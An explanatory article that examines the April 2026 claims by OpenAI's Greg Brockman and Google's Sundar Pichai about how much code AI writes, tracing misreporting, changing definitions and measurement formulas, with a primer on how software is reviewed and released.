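# How much code AI writes at OpenAI and Google: the claims of April and May 2026 and the evidence

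## How software is written, reviewed and released

Software engineering is the work of planning, writing, checking and maintaining computer programs. A program begins as source code, which is text in a language such as Python or Java that a computer carries out as instructions. An online shop, for example, runs on code that displays the goods, adds up the basket, takes the payment and sends the invoice. All of this code together is the shop's code base. Engineers (also called developers or programmers) add to it, correct it, and spend a good deal of time working out what code written by earlier colleagues was meant to do.

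Since 2022, many programmers have had help from large language models, AI systems that produce text, including code. Writing code is only one step in changing a program, and even a very small change goes through most of the other steps.

### A discount rule, from request to merge

Suppose the shop's sales manager wants customers to get 10% off orders of €100 or more. The manager enters the request in an issue tracker, a shared list of tasks. Developers usually discuss the requirements there before one of them takes on the task, according to *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026).

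This request leaves open whether the delivery charge counts towards the €100 and whether the discount can be combined with a voucher. It also leaves refunds unclear. If a customer buys two €60 lamps for €108 and returns one, the shop could refund €60, €54, or €48, since the remaining lamp no longer qualifies for a discount. Someone with authority over the shop's prices has to decide.

Then comes the design. The checkout page, the invoice and the refund system may each calculate an order's total. An engineer can put the rule in one place that all three use, or copy it into each of them, which may be quicker today and leaves three copies to correct later. With that settled, the heart of the change takes two lines of Python:

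```
if order_total >= 100:
    order_total = order_total * 0.90
```

The sign `>=` means "at least". If the engineer wrote `>` instead, a customer whose order came to exactly €100 would pay full price, and no error message would appear. The engineer makes the edit on a branch, a separate version of the code where unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else, and saves it as a commit, a set of related edits with a short description.

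Next the engineer writes tests. One checks that an order of €99.99 still costs €99.99, another that an order of €100 now costs €90. The engineer adds them to the shop's test suite, a set of automatic checks that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The older tests run too, in case the discount has broken gift cards. But a test suite covers only the cases somebody thought of, so a wrong refund for the returned lamp will pass if nobody wrote a test for it.

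The engineer now opens a pull request, which proposes a change to the shared code base. Google calls this a changelist. In code review, someone other than the author reads and approves the change. Google describes its procedure in a book about its engineering practice, written before coding agents existed. The author uploads the change, and a review tool shows how it differs from the existing code. Reviewers comment and the author revises, sometimes several times, before a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me".

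At Google, a code change needs approval on three points. Another engineer must confirm that the code does what its author claims and that other people can understand it. An owner of that part of the code base must agree that the change belongs there. Someone Google has certified in the programming language must confirm that the code follows the language's style and good practice. One reviewer usually covers all three, and an author who is both an owner and certified in the language needs only the first approval from a colleague.

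In its book, Google attaches more importance to using code review to check that other people will understand the code than to catching errors, because people will read the code many more times than they write it. A reviewer of the discount calculation might accept the arithmetic but still ask why the number 100 appears without explanation. Once the reviewer is satisfied, the author can merge the change into the shared code base.

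### Staging, production and maintenance

Merging the code may not make the discount available to customers. They get it through a release, a version of the software that the company makes available for use. Many companies first install a new version in staging, a trial copy of the system where staff can place made-up orders with dummy payment cards. Production is the live system and data that customers use.

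Staging and production may run identical code, but a mistake in production does more harm. A wrong discount in staging wastes an afternoon, while in production it makes real customers pay the wrong amount. Engineers can revert the change after the merge, which returns the code base to its earlier state, but somebody still has to find and correct the payments. If faulty code has deleted records, the company needs a backup to restore them. Companies therefore tend to restrict which people and programs can access production.

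Maintenance begins after the release and can last for years. The shop may start selling in Switzerland and need a threshold in francs. By then the original author may have left, and another engineer has to find the two lines, understand them and change them without introducing errors into the invoices. Maintainability is how easily other people can make such changes. It is hard to judge on the day of the merge, because a badly written rule and a well-written one give the same price.

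The two lines in the example are new, but the code base they enter may hold millions of lines, some of them decades old. A percentage of new code covers only what a company is adding. If a code base of one million lines grows by 100,000 in a year and AI writes 75% of the addition, those 75,000 lines are less than 7% of the total at the end of the year. Engineers also write new code for existing software. Stack Overflow's *tell us what you really really do not want to spend time* (2025), a survey report from the programmers' question-and-answer site, found that developers spent most of their time on coding tasks writing code for new features and for existing software.

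### Code completion, chat-based editing and coding agents

Code completion, the oldest of the current AI coding tools, suggests the next words or lines while a programmer types. When an engineer types `if order_total`, the rest of the line appears in grey, and the engineer can press one key to accept it or keep typing to ignore it. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, reported that such features worked best when they fitted into what engineers were already doing, and that features engineers had to remember to switch on did not spread. They also found that engineers were increasingly reviewing suggestions instead of writing the code themselves.

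With chat-based editing, the engineer describes the change in ordinary language. At first, engineers had to copy code back and forth between a chatbot and their editor, the program they write code in. Demirer and colleagues date the arrival of chat in two popular coding tools, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, to September 2023. The engineer can now select the code that adds up the basket, type "take 10% off orders of €100 or more", and accept or reject the suggested edit. The engineer still has to find the right code and test the result.

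A coding agent takes a task, reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and continues until it marks the task done. For the discount request, it can search the code base for every place that calculates a total, make the edits, write and run tests, read the error messages and try again. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recalled in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* that people used to get code from ChatGPT and then had to run and test it themselves, but "the coding agents take that step for you now."

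Some agents work while the engineer watches, and others work on their own. GitHub, the website where many programmers keep and share code, introduced one of the second kind in May 2025. A developer assigns it an issue, and it works on a remote machine, prepares a draft pull request and notifies the developer when it has finished. Demirer and colleagues point out that the two kinds overlap, since products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can work either way.

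Sources differ on how far agents reach. In the economic model that Demirer and colleagues use, completion helps only with writing lines, agents working alone can produce everything up to and including the pull request, and no tool takes part in the release. Bhati (2026), in *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle*, gives agents some part in every phase, from drafting the specification to repairing faults after release, with people approving the important steps. That is an outline of an emerging way of working, and few companies need match it at every point. For the discount rule, the possibilities look roughly like this:

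| Step | Code completion | Chat-based editing | Coding agent | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | No part | Can help with the wording | Can draft a detailed specification | The sales manager: what the discount is |
| Design | No part | Can explain existing code | Can propose where the rule goes | The engineer: which design to use |
| Writing | Suggests the next words or lines | Edits a passage on request | Edits files across the code base | The engineer: what to keep |
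| Tests | Suggests lines of a test | Drafts a test on request | Writes and runs tests, then fixes failures | The engineer: which cases matter |
| Pull request | No part | Can summarise the change | Can prepare the whole draft | The engineer: whether it is ready |
| Review and merge | No part | Can explain the change | Can revise it after comments | The reviewer: whether to approve |
| Release | No part | No part | Can run checks beforehand | A person with authority over production |
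| Maintenance | As in writing | As in writing | Can sort fault reports and draft repairs | The engineers responsible for the code |

In practice, engineers have often delegated less than the table allows. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, a 2026 study of developers who use agents, found that developers working on large companies' production software usually delegated only small, well-bounded tasks, which typically took an agent between a few dozen seconds and a minute. Runs of 15 to 25 minutes occurred with prototypes and among the most practised users. Delegation does seem to be spreading to later steps. Over seven months of sessions, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, found a shift towards using Claude to run code and deploy it, which means installing it where people will use it.

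Developers remain responsible for code that AI writes for them. Brian Houck noted in *The AI-native developer*, a newsletter summary of research he co-wrote, that developers now put their names on code they did not directly write. Review is then their main way of understanding the code they are responsible for.

### How much of an engineer's week goes on writing code

Developers spend about 14% of their week writing code, according to *The AI-Native Developer* (Choudhuri, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2026), part of the research that Houck summarised. Meetings take about 13%, security and compliance 11%, debugging (finding and fixing faults) 11%, system design 9%, customer support 7% and code review 6%.

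The figure is uncertain. It appears to come from a survey described in *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025), in which 484 Microsoft developers reported in June and July 2024 how many hours they had spent on each activity over the previous five working days. Only 8% of the people invited completed it, and Microsoft was running a security drive at the time, which may partly explain the hours spent on security. Kumar and colleagues put coding at about 11%, probably because they read the median off a chart, while the later article used the average. Either figure amounts to between four and six hours of a 40-hour week.

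Other estimates are higher, largely because they define coding differently. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites two industry surveys that put coding at 16%, and another whose figure exceeds 60% because it includes related work such as debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). A small group of developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) estimated 29% for writing code alone.

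Chen and Stratton, in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, counted tasks instead of hours, using descriptions of roughly 17 million work items at 500 firms. Before the firms adopted AI, 54% of an engineer's monthly tasks relied on coding and needed little knowledge of the company. That is compatible with 14% of the hours, since a "coding task" such as the discount rule also involves questions, tests and waiting for a reviewer. Adoption raised the share of such tasks by one percentage point. The engineers used Copilot and Cursor interactively, so the result may not apply to agents that work alone.

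Engineers probably spend fewer hours typing code than they did in 2024. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed engineers at two points in time, and 80% and then 82% reported spending less time writing code. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) used direct observation, in the form of labelled screen recordings of work on 74 tasks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller proportion of their time coding and looking things up, and spent some of it instead writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output.

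If writing code takes 14% of a 40-hour week, a tool that wrote all of it instantly and changed nothing else would save less than six hours. Larger savings have to come from the other steps, and agents that debug and test may provide them. Those steps can also take longer if reviewers have more code to review or find it harder to understand.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated*, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that coding agents went from writing 20% of "your code" to writing 80% during December 2025 (JBizNews, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%*).

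## What Greg Brockman said, and what was reported

Brockman made his remark on 20 April 2026 while advising company founders at AI Ascent, a yearly event that the investment firm Sequoia Capital holds in San Francisco. More than 150 founders and researchers took part, according to Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). Alfred Lin, a partner at the firm, interviewed Brockman, and Sequoia published the 28-minute video on 30 April.

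Lin asked how start-ups should build products when the next AI model might make them obsolete. Brockman advised them to "lean in", because the tools had become so useful. According to the transcript, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), he said that "over the course of December" coding agents went from "writing 20% of your code to writing 80% of your code". He said that using them had gone from a sideshow to the main thing a programmer does, and he expected the same to happen to all computer work during 2026.

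Brockman introduced the claim with "I think", cited no measurements and did not define AI-written code, so it is unclear whether he would include a line that an agent wrote and a person then corrected. He was talking to founders, and "your code" most naturally means the code of anyone who uses these tools. Lin did not ask about OpenAI's own use of Codex, its coding agent, until the next question. The figure sounds like an impression, as does the same figure Brockman gave two and a half minutes earlier, when he said that AI was about 80% of the way to artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual task.

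### How "your code" became OpenAI's code

Some reports turned the remark into a statistic about OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) has the error in its title. The article also placed the talk on "Thursday", but the event took place on a Monday and the video came out on a Thursday. The Next Web credited Business Insider with the story, so either outlet may have introduced the error. Brockman's phrasing made the mistake easy, since his sentence begins "we went from" and a listener could take "we" to mean OpenAI.

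Telecom Live's *OpenAI president says AI now writes up to 80% of code* changed the timing. It reported that AI accounted for about 20% of "the code base" around December and that the share had risen since, turning a jump within one month into a rise over several. The term "code base" is also a problem because it covers old code as well as new.

Other outlets stayed closer to what he said. JBizNews wrote of "developer code" and a single month, and by 1 May Shopifreaks' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20%* (2026) had the December dates right and made no claim about OpenAI's share. But the claim about OpenAI's share still spread. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeated The Next Web's headline in his newsletter, in *A model that produces code which compiles and passes the tests*, which argued that such code may still be poor software.

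The Next Web recognized that the figure could mean either that AI wrote 80% of the lines that went into OpenAI's code base or that AI had some part in 80% of the coding work. It preferred the second reading and asked what either would mean for engineers' jobs. Both readings treat 80% as a figure for OpenAI, but Brockman gave no figure for OpenAI in his remark.

### Code, tasks and involvement

Brockman came closest to describing OpenAI's own code on Shane Parrish's podcast, the Knowledge Project, in an episode listed as released on 22 April (Parrish, 2026, *OpenAI Co-Founder*). On how much of the company's code AI now writes, he said "it's hard to know what percent is not" (quoted in Farnam Street, *Greg Brockman*). The Next Web combined this with the 80% figure, but the two don't fit well. The podcast answer suggests that AI was involved in nearly all of OpenAI's code, and that Brockman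 had no exact count.

He had used the numbers 20 and 80 before, in a different claim. In early April the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked him on the Big Technology podcast what had happened in December 2025 to make people trust AI to write code for hours on its own. Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, quotes him as answering that new models went from "being able to do like 20% of your tasks to like 80%". This is a claim about what the models could do, separate from how much of that work programmers then handed over, which depends on their habits and their employers' rules.

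AI's share of tasks can differ widely from its share of code. Suppose the engineers at the online shop finish ten tasks in a week and add 1,000 lines of code. An agent carries out eight small tasks, including the discount rule, and writes 400 lines. The engineers write the other 600 lines by hand for the remaining two tasks, which add a new payment system, and ask a chatbot to explain an error message during each task. AI has then done 80% of the tasks, written 40% of the code and been involved in 100% of the tasks. A headline writer could call any of these figures "AI's share of coding".

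The percentage also depends on whose code is counted. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI wrote 100% of his code. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the figure for Anthropic as a whole was between 70% and 90%.

OpenAI has given definite figures for single projects. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a repository (a project's store of code) that grew to about a million lines in five months. Three engineers, later seven, directed Codex through roughly 1,500 merged pull requests and wrote no code by hand. Hundreds of OpenAI's staff used the product. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reported that Brian Yang of OpenAI told a software conference in November 2026 that his colleagues had since built ChatGPT's public advertising product with Codex agents and no human-written code.

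Both cases make clear what the 100% refers to, and they show that a small team can build working software without typing the code. But the agent had written the first repository from the start, and a team that inherits twenty years of other people's code has a harder job. Neither case gives a percentage for OpenAI as a whole. The company's own research on Codex, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), doesn't give one either. It measured how much staff used the tool and how much text it produced.

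### What changed in November and December 2025

Programmers outside OpenAI noticed a change in the same weeks. Willison puts it in November, when OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Opus 4.5 came out only in late November, as the news digest Briefly noted, so many people would have first used it in December. That probably explains why Willison dates the change to November and Brockman dates it to December.

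According to Willison, both models were only somewhat better than their predecessors, but the improvement crossed a threshold. Earlier models wrote code that mostly worked but needed very close attention, while the new ones did what he asked almost every time. By April 2026, about 95% of the code he produced was code he had not typed himself. That figure includes small edits, such as renaming a variable or adding a particular line, in which he told the AI exactly what to write.

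Andrej Karpathy, a former AI researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, gave the same numbers three months before Brockman. In October 2025 he had said that AI agents "just don't work". In a post summarised in The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he said he did about 80% of his coding by hand in November and left 20% to agents, then the reverse in December. Brockman may have had this post in mind, or the two men may have had similar experiences and rounded the numbers in the same way.

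Karpathy said roughly what he was counting. He described his November work as "80% manual+autocomplete coding and 20% agents", which puts code completion on the human side. A company that counts accepted completions as AI-written would have reported a higher AI share for the same work. Karpathy was also describing only his own coding. The newsletter writer addyo, in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, thought such a reversal might apply more to new or personal projects than to existing software.

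In February Karpathy went further. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, he wrote, with "a number of asterisks", that coding agents "basically didn't work before December" and had basically worked since. Another programmer, Obie Fernandez, had written something similar while the change was happening. Willison (2025) quoted him on 13 December as saying he felt that typing code himself had become a waste of time for someone with his experience.

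Brockman gave Kantrowitz two reasons for the improvement. OpenAI had better base models, the product of the first and largest stage of training, and it had changed what the models practised on. The models had long done well in programming competitions but had never encountered the messy code bases that companies have, so OpenAI set up a team around the middle of 2025 to close that gap. Brockman thought the progress had been more gradual than it felt, because the models had started from 20%, not zero.

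Brockman's own evidence was a website that had taken him months to build when he was learning to code. For years he had tested each AI model by asking it to build the site. During 2025 this took about four hours and a series of prompts, but in December a single prompt produced a good version.

At AI Ascent he told a story about a more demanding job. A systems engineer at OpenAI, who works on the low-level code that determines how fast a system runs, had written a design document for a complicated optimisation and planned to give his team a week to carry it out. On a whim, he handed the document to the model and went to bed. The model wrote a first version, found that it was slow, added code to measure what was happening, and ran a profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time. It then revised the code several times and had finished by the time the engineer woke up.

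The story is impressive, but it doesn't quite support the December date. The same engineer had told Brockman that he got no value from GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 or 5.3, which include one of the two models Willison credits with the turning point and two later ones. For this engineer, the change seems to have come some time after December, which suggests that it came at different times for different kinds of programming. The story is also a single success that the company's president chose to tell, and it would help to know how often engineers woke up to useless results.

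These accounts make it likely that there was a real change at the end of 2025. But they come from skilled programmers, most of whom could choose what to work on, and they don't show that the share of code written by AI at a typical company went from 20% to 80%. Willison finds that using agents well takes all of his 25 years of experience. Karpathy, though enthusiastic, compared the models to "sloppy junior developers" who make subtle conceptual errors, according to The Decoder. He also complained that they act on wrong assumptions without asking and make their solutions too complicated.

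### OpenAI's commercial interest

OpenAI makes money when people use coding agents. A few minutes before the remark, Brockman said that the company buys, rents and builds computing power, and "we resell it at a margin". An agent needs much more computing power than code completion does. The founders listening to him were potential customers. By June 2026 Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, over six times as many as in February, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

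Brockman's audience also included investors. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had raised $122 billion in 2026 and hoped to go public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. It also cited Han-Chung Lee, a machine learning engineer, who distrusts companies' internal figures on AI productivity because they tend to serve adoption targets and outsiders can't audit them. His objection applies even more to Brockman's remark, which contained nothing an auditor could check.

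So a founder has good reason not to read "your code" as a forecast for their own company. The commercial interest is a weaker reason to doubt the December change itself. Willison was not selling Codex, and he credited Anthropic's model as much as OpenAI's. Brockman too spoke of coding agents in general. That month he also made statements that would not help sales, telling Kantrowitz that OpenAI had fallen behind on making its models usable in real code bases and that AI still struggled with some very basic tasks.

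Brockman also has first-hand experience. According to a TIME profile cited by The Next Web, he codes for about 80% of a working week of 60 to 100 hours. He would therefore know what the tools do for him, but few of the founders he was advising work as he does or have a company like OpenAI around them.

### Who answers for merged code

According to Shopifreaks, Brockman said that while OpenAI uses agents, it ensures a human is responsible for all code that is merged. OpenAI already had this rule in December 2025, when the host of its online event about Codex introduced the subject as building software faster while "keeping humans responsible for every line that ships".

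Brockman had told Kantrowitz that if someone's agent breaks a website and users suffer, "it's not really the agent's fault. It's your fault." He compared the user of an agent to a person who hires a general contractor to build a house, and who needn't follow every detail but should care when one is wrong. In his view, people can stop attending to the mechanical parts of the work once they have built up trust in the system doing them.

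The rule settles who is to blame for a mistake but not how closely that person has to read the code. If an agent writes `>` instead of `>=` in the shop's discount rule, the engineer who merges the change is responsible for the overcharges, whether they studied the line or only saw that the tests had passed. Yang's account of the advertising product gives some idea of how OpenAI handles code that no person wrote. InfoQ reported that his colleagues used several layers of tests, ran agents in sandboxes (closed-off environments that limit the damage they can do) and reviewed pull requests in batches. Yang still listed sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents among the problems, and he advised other companies to adopt the method gradually.

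## Google's figures, from 25% in 2024 to 75% in 2026

Unlike OpenAI, Google has several times given a figure for the whole company, sometimes on the earnings calls where its parent company, Alphabet, presents quarterly results to analysts. In his published remarks from the call of 29 October 2024, Pichai (2024) said that AI generated "more than a quarter of all new code" at Google. The number was useful to him because, as McKenna (2024) noted in Fortune the next day, some people accused technology companies of promoting AI on such calls, and spending heavily on it, without reporting any tangible gain.

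Pichai raised the figure in April 2025 on Alphabet's *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025), when an analyst asked where Google was using generative AI internally. The next company figure in an earnings transcript came from Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief, on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). When an analyst asked how the company would find savings to help pay for its investments, she said that agents wrote about half of its code.

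Google announced the 75% figure on 22 April 2026 at Google Cloud Next, a conference in Las Vegas for its cloud computing customers. BizTech Magazine (2026) reported that Pichai spoke in a video message. He also published a written post.

| Date | Speaker | Occasion | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2024 | Pichai | Earnings call, prepared remarks | "more than a quarter of all new code"; "generated by AI, then reviewed and accepted by engineers" |
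| 24 April 2025 | Pichai | Earnings call, answer to a question | "25% of code that's checked in involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions"; now "well over 30%" |
| June 2025 | Pichai | Lex Fridman's podcast | "30% of code now uses AI-generated suggestions or whatever it is" |
| Autumn 2025 | Pichai | Looking back in the keynote of April 2026 | "50% last fall" |
| February 2026 | Ashkenazi | Earnings call, answer to a question | "About 50% of our codes are written by agents, coding agents" |
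| 22 April 2026 | Pichai | Video message in the keynote | "nearly 75% of all new code"; "AI generated and approved by engineers" |
| 22 April 2026 | Pichai | Written post | "75% of all new code" |

The transcript of the *Google Cloud Next '26 Opening Keynote* (2026) includes the word "nearly", but the post, which Google's *Featured authors* page lists as *Cloud Next '26: Momentum and innovation at Google scale*, omits it. Kanchwala (2026) quoted the version without it in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*. Pichai's exact figure may have been 73% or 74%, but the difference hardly matters.

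The share Google reported rose faster over time. It grew by somewhat more than five percentage points in the first six months, nearly twenty in the next six or so, and 25 in the half-year after that. Semafor's series of 25%, 50% and 75% looks like a steady climb because it omits the April 2025 figure. Engineers may have taken up better tools during 2025, and Google may also have changed what it was counting.

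### Whether Google counted the same thing each time

The October 2024 statement most naturally means that AI wrote at least 25 of every 100 new lines. Six months later, Pichai described the figure as the share of checked-in (merged) code that "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions", which could be a very different quantity. Suppose the engineers at the online shop merge ten changes of 100 lines each and accept a ten-line AI suggestion in three of them. AI would be involved in 30% of the changes but would have written only 3% of the lines.

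Reporters interpreted the remark differently. Digital Watch's *Google boosts AI in coding and cloud growth* (2025) reported that more than 30% of all Google's code was "written with the help of AI", and also that developers accepted suggestions in nearly one of every three code changes. CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) applied the 30% to employees who accept AI-suggested code, which is wrong because Pichai was talking about code. Digital Watch's claim about code changes could be right, but nothing Pichai said confirms or rules it out.

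Pichai does not seem to have considered the exact phrasing important, since he said "or whatever it is". The October 2024 wording is probably the better guide to what Google measured, because it came from a prepared text. In April 2025 he was answering a question, and he introduced the older number with "I think".

Ashkenazi's claim that coding agents had written half of Google's code by February 2026 is the hardest to take literally. It would mean that engineers had already handed over whole tasks on a huge scale, but in April Pichai said that Google was "now shifting to truly agentic workflows". Ashkenazi also left out the word "new", and agents can't have written half of a code base that is more than twenty years old. It seems more likely that she was repeating an established figure in her own words, since she referred to coding productivity as something Pichai had mentioned before, and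 Kanchwala reported that she had already put the share at nearly half in late 2025.

The date of her figure affects the comparison with Brockman, who dated the leap in coding agents to December 2025. If AI still wrote only half of Google's new code in February, the company saw no great jump in December, and the share then rose to three quarters in less than three months. If she was using the autumn number, the rise could have come at any point in the winter. Google's figures are therefore consistent with a rapid change around the turn of the year, but they don't show when it happened. Even the largest rise consistent with them is much smaller than Brockman's leap from 20% to 80%.

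The tools changed too. Google's researchers were writing about code completion in 2024, and in April 2025 Pichai still spoke of "early agentic workflows". An engineer who accepts a completion still types the rest, while one using an agent may only have to approve a finished change. Pichai's wording changed similarly, from "accepted" in 2024 to "approved" in 2026.

Google's figures probably began as a measure of accepted suggestions and came to include a good deal of delegated work. Google has published formulas for AI code share, but Pichai didn't tie his figures to any of them. We can safely conclude that AI wrote a much larger share of Google's new code in 2026 than in 2024, but we can be less sure that the share tripled, because the 25% and 75% figures may measure different things.

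### The limits of "new code" and "approved by engineers"

"New code" excludes the code Google already had, but it may well include lines rewritten in software that does the same job as before. In the keynote, Pichai described one such project, a code migration, which moves existing software to a different technical basis. He said agents and engineers finished it six times faster than they could have a year earlier.

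EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) pointed out that both of Pichai's percentages concern only Google. They are not estimates of the industry's share.

The phrase "approved by engineers" limits the claim to code that engineers accepted. If an agent produces four versions of the shop's discount rule and the engineer rejects three, only the fourth can count toward the 75%. The figure therefore does not measure how often AI's attempts succeed, and it could be that high even if many of them failed.

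The phrase describes the review that every change at Google normally goes through, so it is weaker as a safeguard than it sounds. Pichai did not say how long reviewers spent on AI-written changes or how often they asked for corrections.

Pichai was also speaking to customers. He said Google wants to be "customer zero" for its own technology, gave the coding figure as his first example, and ended by announcing a platform on which companies can build and manage agents. That is a reason to expect that he chose a flattering statistic, but not that he invented one. Listeners could also easily have confused the coding figure with an unrelated one. About two minutes before Pichai spoke, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had said that nearly 75% of its customers used its AI products.

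### Pichai's statements after April 2026

A week after the keynote, in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) repeated almost word for word a line about engineers orchestrating "fully autonomous digital task forces". In his prepared remarks he left out the 75% figure and added only that the engineers were "building at a faster velocity".

*Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), the prepared remarks published on 22 July, also contains no figure for the share of code written by AI. Pichai instead described a Chrome team that was "on track" to finish in three months a job planned to take two years, by having AI models reorganise the existing code. He credited Antigravity, Google's platform for coding with agents, with having "completely accelerated how we build internally".

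According to *Pichai Says Google Needs Gemini 4 To Compete At The Frontier* (Southern, 2026), Pichai named coding on the same call as an area where Google had to improve, and said it needed Gemini 4, its next AI model, to compete at the frontier. Google had already reported that AI generated 75% of its new code. A company can evidently reach a high share with models that its chief executive thinks need to improve at coding, so the percentage is a poor way to rank AI companies by the quality of their tools.

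EconoTimes was still using the April number on 21 October 2026. The next day, Fraga (2026) reported in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, a Portuguese-language article on the site Google Discovery, that Pichai no longer considers the percentage of AI-written code relevant. Google instead tracks productivity and quality in work with its model Gemini 4 Argon. One reason to drop the older measure is that a share of 75% can rise by only another 25 points, however much the tools improve. But Pichai had preferred a different measure long before then.

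### The estimated 10% gain in engineering speed

In June 2025 the podcast host Lex Fridman asked Pichai how worried programmers should be about their jobs. According to the transcript reproduced on Amplenote, Pichai mentioned the 30% figure, then said "the most important metric" was how much AI had increased Google's "engineering velocity". He called this increase tough to measure, and Google estimated it at 10%.

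Velocity could mean hours freed, changes merged or features released, and each would give a different result. Taken at face value, a 10% gain is large for a company of Google's size, like hiring one more engineer for every ten it employed. But it is much smaller than people might expect when they hear that AI helps write 30% of the code.

The two numbers can both be right, because writing code is only part of the job. Let *w* be the proportion of working time that engineers spend writing code, *s* the share of the code that AI writes, and *f* the fraction of the writing time that AI saves on its share. If nothing else changes, the gain in speed is:

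```
gain = 1 / (1 - w × s × f) - 1
```

The survey of Microsoft developers described earlier put *w* at about 14%, or 5.6 hours of a 40-hour week. If AI writes 75% of the code and the engineer spends no time on that part, the engineer saves 4.2 hours. That means doing 40 hours' worth of work in 35.8, a gain of about 12%. If instructing the AI and reviewing its output take up half the time saved, the gain falls to about 6%.

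| Share of code written by AI | Gain if AI saves all the writing time on its share | Gain if AI saves half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 2% |
| 75% | 12% | 6% |
| 100% | 16% | 8% |

These illustrations are not estimates for Google, whose engineers may divide their week differently, but they suggest that Google's 10% gain was somewhat high for a code share of 30%. AI may also have saved time on other work, such as finding bugs or understanding unfamiliar code, or Google's engineers may spend more of their week writing code. One small group of developers estimated that they spent 29% of their week writing code. At that level, a 30% share would give a gain of almost 10% if AI saved all the time engineers would have spent writing that share.

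The share can also rise without saving anybody time, because AI can add code that people would never have written. If the shop's engineers keep writing 700 lines a week by hand and an agent adds 2,100 lines of extra tests, AI writes 75% of the new code, but the engineers deliver new features no faster than before. The extra tests may still reduce the number of faults. AI may also write the easy lines first. If the 30% consisted mostly of routine code that an engineer could type without thinking, it would account for much less than 30% of the effort.

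Since 2025, Pichai's examples of speed have mostly been single projects: the sixfold migration and the eightfold Chrome job. Neither updates the 10% figure. He selected both successes, and both reworked existing software, where engineers can use the old program as a guide and test the new one against it. The Chrome figure compares a three-month version, unfinished when he described it, with a two-year plan that nobody carried out. Semafor remarked that outsiders can hardly check such time claims.

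Even large gains of this kind can have little effect on the company's average. If AI made 1% of Google's engineering work eight times faster and the other 99% went on as before, its engineering as a whole would be less than 1% faster.

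## What a percentage of AI-written code counts

An AI code share is the amount of code attributed to AI divided by some total, and neither quantity has a standard definition. Google's engineers have published two shares for the same four weeks of work, 28.7% and 70.6%. Both are correct and differ only in what the total includes.

Even companies that make the tools have found the percentage hard to measure. In October 2025 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that the tool wrote most code, but he would not give a percentage. "We're still working on the science," he said in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2025).

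### Google's two formulas

In June 2024 Chandra and Tabachnyk reported that code completion accounted for 50% of code characters at Google. They defined the share like this:

```
share = accepted AI characters / (accepted AI characters + typed characters)
```

This fraction excludes text that engineers copied and pasted. A share of 50% therefore meant that engineers accepted one character from the AI for every character they typed.

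Google later published a formula with a larger total. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, added most pasted text:

```
share = accepted AI characters / (accepted AI + typed + pasted characters)
```

They left out only whole-file pastes and pastes of 1,000 characters or more. Over four weeks in March 2025, code completion reached 28.7% by this formula and 70.6% without the pasted text.

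The two percentages imply that for every 100 characters engineers accepted from the AI, they typed about 42 and pasted about 207. Accepted characters are 70.6% of accepted and typed characters combined, so those total 100 / 0.706, or about 141.6. Accepted characters are 28.7% of the total once pasted characters are included, so that total is 100 / 0.287, or about 348.4.

| Where the characters came from | Number | Share with pasted text | Share without it |
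|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted from AI | 100 | 28.7% | 70.6% |
| Typed | 42 | 12% | 29.4% |
| Pasted | 207 | 59.3% | Left out |

The formula credits AI with 28.7% of the total, and people typed about 12%. Most of the rest was text that already existed somewhere. Some of it may have been old Google code that an engineer moved from one file to another. Some may also have come from a chatbot, since the formula counts only suggestions accepted in the editor as AI-written, and an answer copied from a chat window would count as pasted text.

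Either total can be reasonable. A team that wants to know how much typing its tool replaces can leave out pasted code, because pasting is not writing. But when a company announces a share of "all new code", readers would normally expect the total to include a pasted function that ends up in its product.

Any link between these formulas and Pichai's figures is inference, but his early figures look more like the version with pasted text. He told investors "more than a quarter" four months after Chandra and Tabachnyk reported 50%, and the share is unlikely to have halved while Google was improving its tools. The 28.7% for March 2025 is also close to the "well over 30%" he gave in April. The 28.7% figure covers only code completion, and other AI features in Google's editor could explain the gap. But his wording that April suggested he may have been counting merged changes instead.

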